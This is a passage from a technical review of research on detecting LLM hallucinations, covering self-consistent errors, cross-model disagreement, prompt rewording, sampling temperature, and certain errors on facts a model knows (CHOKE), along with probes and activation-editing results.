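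Other methods avoid labels. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) compares sampled answers from two models, which Tan and colleagues estimate takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) drew two answers from each of five models, for a total of ten, the number often used for semantic entropy. In the 5% of cases where a model's own samples agreed most, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than correct ones did.

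Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, need only one pass to measure the probability a second model assigns to the first model's words. In their example, Llama-3-8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that token a low probability. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B's answers from memory, the measure's AUROC was 0.75, lower than the 0.82 for Qwen's own entropy.

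### Changing the prompt instead of the random seed

Repeated sampling changes only the random seed. A model may give the same answer in all 16 samples and still change it when the question is reworded. *SAC3* (2023) gives an early example in which a model consistently denied that 3691 is prime, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it. When the question was reworded, the same model correctly answered that the only factors of 3691 are 1 and itself.

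In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied this on eight benchmarks with 16 models. They shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

The study counts the answer to a question as stable if two randomly chosen prompts have at least a 0.8 probability of leading to the same answer. With ten prompts, about nine have to agree. A stable wrong answer is a persistent error. Every unstable answer counts as randomness, even if the usual prompt happens to produce the right one.

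On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy was about 35% and varied by less than half a point between prompts, but its choice changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its choice on only 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of how the options were ordered. The untuned Llama3-8B changed its answer with the order, so a user who asked more than once would at least have some warning.

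Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, as expected for questions about common misconceptions, while errors on Med-HALT were much more random. Asking a question in several ways can expose unstable answers, including some about facts the model knows. Correcting persistent errors requires outside evidence or better training data.

Ganesh and colleagues also conclude that common detectors measure consistency instead of correctness, which is too strong as a general claim. On TruthfulQA, a score based on token probabilities differed clearly between stable and unstable answers ($p < 0.001$) but not between right and wrong ones ($p = 0.90$). On another benchmark, however, a sampling-based score separated right from wrong answers ($p = 0.001$) better than stable from unstable ones ($p = 0.058$). The tests also compare averages for each model, so they don't show how well a detector sorts individual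 answers.

The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and Tan and colleagues did not reword their questions. It is therefore still unknown how many self-consistent errors changing the prompt would expose.

### Sampling temperature

Samples are more likely to agree at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the chance rises to 83%. The error is then about four times as likely to count as self-consistent, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

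*HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, though they also occurred at 1. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions on which all samples agreed, but did not consistently improve error detection because some of the added variation was unrelated to errors.

Repeated errors are also common at higher temperatures. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Part of the agreement came from a bias toward certain option positions, which would not affect open-ended questions.

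Repeated errors are common, but their measured share also depends on how strictly a program matches answers. When Darshan and colleagues grouped answers by shared words, 59% to 77% of the errors by Qwen and Llama counted as repeated. When they required answers to entail each other, the range fell to 23% to 56%.

### Wrong reference answers

Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the judge's marks by hand and disagreed with one, so the judge compares answers with the reference reliably, but the reference may be false or out of date. When it is, a model that has learned the correct answer will probably repeat it in every sample, and the test will count that answer as a self-consistent error. Larger models would do this more often, which could contribute to the flat or slightly rising trend.

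Bad references would also make detectors look worse, because a detector cannot separate a mislabeled correct answer from other correct answers. But they would have to be very common to explain the whole drop. If a share $e$ of the supposed errors were really correct, and the probe otherwise kept its score of 0.92, its AUROC would be

$$0.92\,(1-e) + 0.5\,e.$$

$e$ would have to be about 31% to bring this down to 0.79. Such a high share is unlikely, because two good models would often give the same true answer to a question with a false reference, and these cases should then appear among the errors they share. Shared errors were only 9.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3.1-70B.

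### What causes a repeated error

Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, misconceptions in the training data and biases from fine-tuning, but they tested neither. If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, other models trained on similar text should share more of the errors. The low overlap is some evidence against this for trivia and science questions, though a larger model may have learned to avoid some misconceptions.

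Wang, Dong and colleagues showed in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) that models can make confident errors without training on repeated false text. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on accurate profiles of half of them. In some versions of the data, a surname usually went with a particular birthplace or employer. As this link grew stronger, detectors based on token probabilities and hidden states got much worse at finding false answers. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

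Models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern. A model's ten samples agreed more with each other when its answer and the subject of the question often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is only a correlation, and well-documented subjects differ in other ways that could explain it. The controlled experiment shows that misleading associations can cause confident errors, but it doesn't measure how many real errors they cause.

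Wrong answers can also match more often when a model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. On a set of math problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. Matches increased with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

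Reasoning also reduced the models' error rates, so more agreement among the errors does not necessarily mean more repeated errors in total. The benchmarks were mostly math and science exams, where a model can repeat the same faulty reasoning and reach the same wrong answer. Reasoning may have less effect on errors about facts that a model cannot work out, such as a person's birthplace.

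## Wrong answers given with certainty by models that know the right one

Some errors that a model repeats in every sample disappear when the prompt changes. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered "hydrogen chloride" every time. But when the prompt opened with a child asking for help with a school project, it answered "hydrogen gas" and gave the first token of that answer a probability of 0.98. The semantic entropy of its samples was practically zero, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

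In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) named such cases CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tests a wider range of prompts and places these errors in a broader scheme.

### Separating knowledge from certainty

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into those a model makes because it doesn't know the answer and those it makes despite knowing it. *HACK* also divides them by whether the model was certain of its answer, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates these with the acid question, but only the first row is a real case.

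| Combination, with its name in *HACK* | Illustration | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer, certain of the error ("certainty misalignment") | Answers correctly with one prompt, and "hydrogen gas" in every sample with another | Rewording the prompt, a probe, shifting activations |
| Knows the answer, uncertain ("hesitation") | Samples split between "hydrogen chloride" and "hydrogen gas" | Combining samples, or a decoding method that favors the right token |
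| Lacks the answer, certain of the error ("uninformed guess") | Answers "hydrogen gas" however the question is worded | An outside source, or a second model that knows the answer |
| Lacks the answer, uncertain ("informed hedging") | Samples name hydrogen, chlorine and oxygen | Abstaining when samples disagree, or an outside source |

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, which could teach a model to decline to answer in the two cases where it is uncertain, but would do little in the cases where it is certain.

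### How an altered prompt brings out the error

The experiments in *HACK* work as follows.

1. The model sees three worked examples and answers a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5.
2. If all six answers match the reference, the researchers count the fact as known. If none do, they count it as missing. They drop the questions in between.
3. They put a new opening and one worked example before each known question, and the model answers with greedy decoding.
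4. If the answer is now wrong, they measure how certain the model was of it.

The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each gave six answers per question. On TriviaQA, they got all six right for about 66% of questions and none right for about 30%. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, they got all six right for 31% to 35% and none right for 60% to 64%. Few questions in either set had a mix of right and wrong answers.

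The openings fall into four groups. Some tell the model to be accurate, and others speak as a character, such as a nervous grandmother. The "Alice-Bob" opening describes a hard test that Bob only needs to pass, and contains deliberate typos. The "realistic" group includes plain requests for help with a tricky question.

With these openings, the three models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA facts wrong and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions facts. Telling a model to be truthful did not prevent errors. After one such instruction, Llama changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from polar bear to Arctic fox. The pressure and typos in the Alice-Bob opening added few errors. Llama's error rate on TriviaQA was 6.2% with that opening and 5.2% with the realistic ones.

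To check the split between known and missing facts, the researchers shifted activations toward those of correct answers, much as ITI does. This should help mainly where the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of those on missing facts. This supports the split, although most errors on known facts remained.

### Measuring certainty and setting the threshold

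The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (skipping filler such as "The answer is"), the gap between that probability and the next token's, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1. Each gives a score, $C$, which is higher when the model is more certain. They then chose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones:

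$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big(\#\{\text{wrong answers with } C > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with } C < t\}\Big).$$

The threshold was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes it stricter. Suppose a model gives 1,000 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and raising the threshold would move 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones to the uncertain side. With all the answers counted, this would add 30 misclassifications overall, so the threshold would stay where it is. With 50 answers of each kind, it would remove 20 misclassifications and add two or three, so the threshold would rise.

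The table shows the percentage of errors on known facts that were above the threshold, for three of the six models in the main comparison.

| Model | Question set | First-token probability | Probability gap | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 42.1 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 22.4 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 27.2 | 31.2 |
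| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 24.8 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 29.0 | 24.0 |

Across all six models, the share ranged from 9% to 43%. It can depend as much on the measure of certainty as on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, token probability gave 27% on TriviaQA and 30% on Natural Questions, while semantic entropy gave 15% and 20%.

These are shares of errors, not of all answers. With realistic openings, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers on about 5% of the TriviaQA facts it knew. If it made 18% of those errors with certainty, it made CHOKE errors on about 1% of the facts it knew. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives just under 4%.

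Simhi and colleagues found that many of these errors remained under a stricter threshold, and that instruction-tuned models were more confident in their errors. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors on known facts had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's had at least 0.9. The larger Gemma-2-27B was also at least as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

#### Whether certain errors are a distinct group

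*HACK* argues that CHOKE errors are not just noise, because they recur across prompts. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the overlap between the CHOKE errors under two prompts (shared errors divided by all errors in either set) averaged 41%. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 14%.

However, the model's least certain errors recurred almost as often. In one comparison of two prompts, the overlap was 35% for the most certain errors and 29% for an equal number of the least certain. Much of the recurrence on this model is therefore probably because a question's certainty score changes little between prompts. The evidence for a distinct group is stronger for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the figures were 31% and 16%.

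### How existing methods handle these errors

The researchers also tested methods that make a model abstain when an answer looks doubtful, and measured the share of CHOKE errors each one caught. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share, followed by methods based on uncertainty. Probes on a middle layer caught more. A probe trained on data that was 65% CHOKE errors caught the most, beating the existing methods by 1% to 5%.

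Methods based on uncertainty were bound to do badly here because the researchers selected the errors for high certainty. The ordinary probe caught CHOKE errors almost as often as other errors, which is more informative. Probes trained on errors from one kind of opening also worked on the others, with a loss of less than 5%, although they were tested only within the same question set. But catching an error in these tests only means declining to answer, even though the model can give the right answer.

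### What counts as known, wrong, natural and certain

A model can pass the knowledge test on a fact it is fairly unsure of. Suppose that at temperature 1 it gives the right answer a probability of 0.67 and a single wrong answer the remaining 0.33. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.8, and the chance that all five samples are right is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The greedy answer is also right, so about a third of such facts would count as known. The test can also miss knowledge, because a model may store a fact without giving it in any of its six answers.

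The classification was fairly stable when the researchers varied the number of samples, their temperature and the choice of worked examples, but it agreed only about 80% of the time with a version that used no worked examples. The altered prompts contain one worked example instead of three, so the new opening may not have caused every error. Whether or not this counts as knowledge, it matters to users that a model reliably answers a question correctly with one ordinary prompt and gets it wrong with another.

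Some answers counted as wrong may be correct. Simhi and colleagues list six examples, and two of the answers are defensible. In one, a model gave "species richness" as the measure of how many different species live in an area, where the reference answer is "biodiversity". In the other, a model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a role she played in the 2018 remake. As with self-consistent errors, such cases would inflate the measured share. In a manual check of 40 errors, the researchers found only one essentially correct answer, which suggests that the problem is small among errors in general, though it could be larger among the certain ones.

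The evidence that the prompts are natural is mixed. Four annotators rated how neutral the prompts sounded, from 1 (very neutral) to 5. The realistic prompts averaged 2.56, which is only moderately neutral, while prompts designed to get around a model's safety training averaged 3.60. The realistic group in the main certainty results also includes the Alice-Bob prompt. However, the researchers found similar requests for help in logs of real conversations, and plain requests also produced CHOKE errors. This is good evidence that the errors can occur in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often they do.

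One of the high-certainty examples in these experiments, the answer "species richness", had a probability of only 0.31, although its semantic entropy was zero. The examples from instruction-tuned models, with probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99, are more convincing. Certainty thresholds also don't carry over well between models. A cutoff of 0.5 might suit Mistral-7B but would let through many more errors from its instruction-tuned version. A developer would need labeled answers to set a new threshold for each model, and probably for each kind of question.

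### Right answers that can be decoded from earlier layers

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside the model instead of testing whether another prompt would bring it out. They used questions from PopQA, such as who wrote a certain book, and 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their analysis concerns the first token of the answer. The model favors the right token if its margin is positive:

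$$M = s_a - s_b,$$

where $s_a$ is the logit of the right token and $s_b$ that of its strongest competitor.

When the margin was negative, the right token was sometimes still "readable" in the middle layers, meaning that it scored higher than all of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. In the eight models of the main experiment, the right token was readable with the logit lens in 23% to 42% of failures, with a corrected version of the lens in 33% to 43%, and with a trained probe in 27% to 31%. With a probe trained on random labels, the rate was 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys.

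Some failures leave evidence of the right answer in the middle layers. But all three reading methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the choice of method strongly affects which answers count as readable.

#### Strengthening the right answer

Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final hidden state so that it supported the right token as strongly as it does in a typical correct answer. For example, if the right token has a logit of 12 and its competitor 14, the edit might raise the right token to 15. It might also raise the competitor to 14.5, because the two tokens' directions overlap, but the right token would now have the higher logit. If the competitor had started at 16, it would still be ahead.

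In the eight main models, this put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures. In five Qwen3 models, the figure was 47% to 85% and was lowest for the smallest model. Weakening the competitor did so in only 3% to 8% of failures in the main models, and random changes of the same size almost never did.

These high figures don't show that the models knew the answers. The edit uses the right answer, so it could also work for a fact the model never learned. Readable failures were somewhat harder to correct than unreadable ones with a similar margin. The edit fixes only the first token, and just 31% to 38% of the full answers came out right.

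#### Copying hidden states between prompts

Another of their experiments is closer to CHOKE. For each of the main models, they found 18 to 45 cases in which the model answered a question correctly with one prompt format but not with another. They copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This made the right token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied the state from a different question.

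The difference between success and failure therefore seems to arise mostly before the last quarter of the layers. This test, unlike the edit to the final state, shows that the model itself can produce the support that the failing run lacks. Ruscio and Thompson did not measure certainty, so the model may have been hesitant in some of these failures.

The results come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version normalized the final hidden state twice, which distorted many of its numbers. The researchers have withdrawn that version's claim that models fall into two groups.

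*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures wrong answers given with less certainty. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the right answer, counted over its different wordings, already had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of hallucinations. The share rose with model size. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3, the wrong one can have at most 0.7, so further samples would sometimes contain the right answer.

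### Why known facts leave more room for internal signals

If a model has a fact but answers wrongly, the same weights can still produce the right answer, and a method needs only to bring it out. Results from shifting activations and copying hidden states both suggest that this is possible. If the model lacks the fact, internal signals can at most show that its answer is doubtful.

Shifting activations for every answer could still do more harm than good. For 1,000 TriviaQA facts that Mistral-7B knows, a realistic opening would lead to about 49 errors at the rates in *HACK*. The shift would correct about 9 of these errors (19%) but make about 25 of the 951 right answers (2.6%) wrong. Using a probe to select which answers to change could limit this harm. If the probe flagged half of the errors and 5% of the right answers, and the same rates applied to the flagged answers, the shift would correct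 about five errors and make about one right answer wrong.

Voting across differently worded prompts might work better, and it needs no access to hidden states. Each kind of opening caused errors on only 4% to 14% of known facts, and for any one model the errors from two kinds overlapped by only 29% to 47%. A vote would therefore often override a wrong answer from one prompt, even when the model was certain of that answer.
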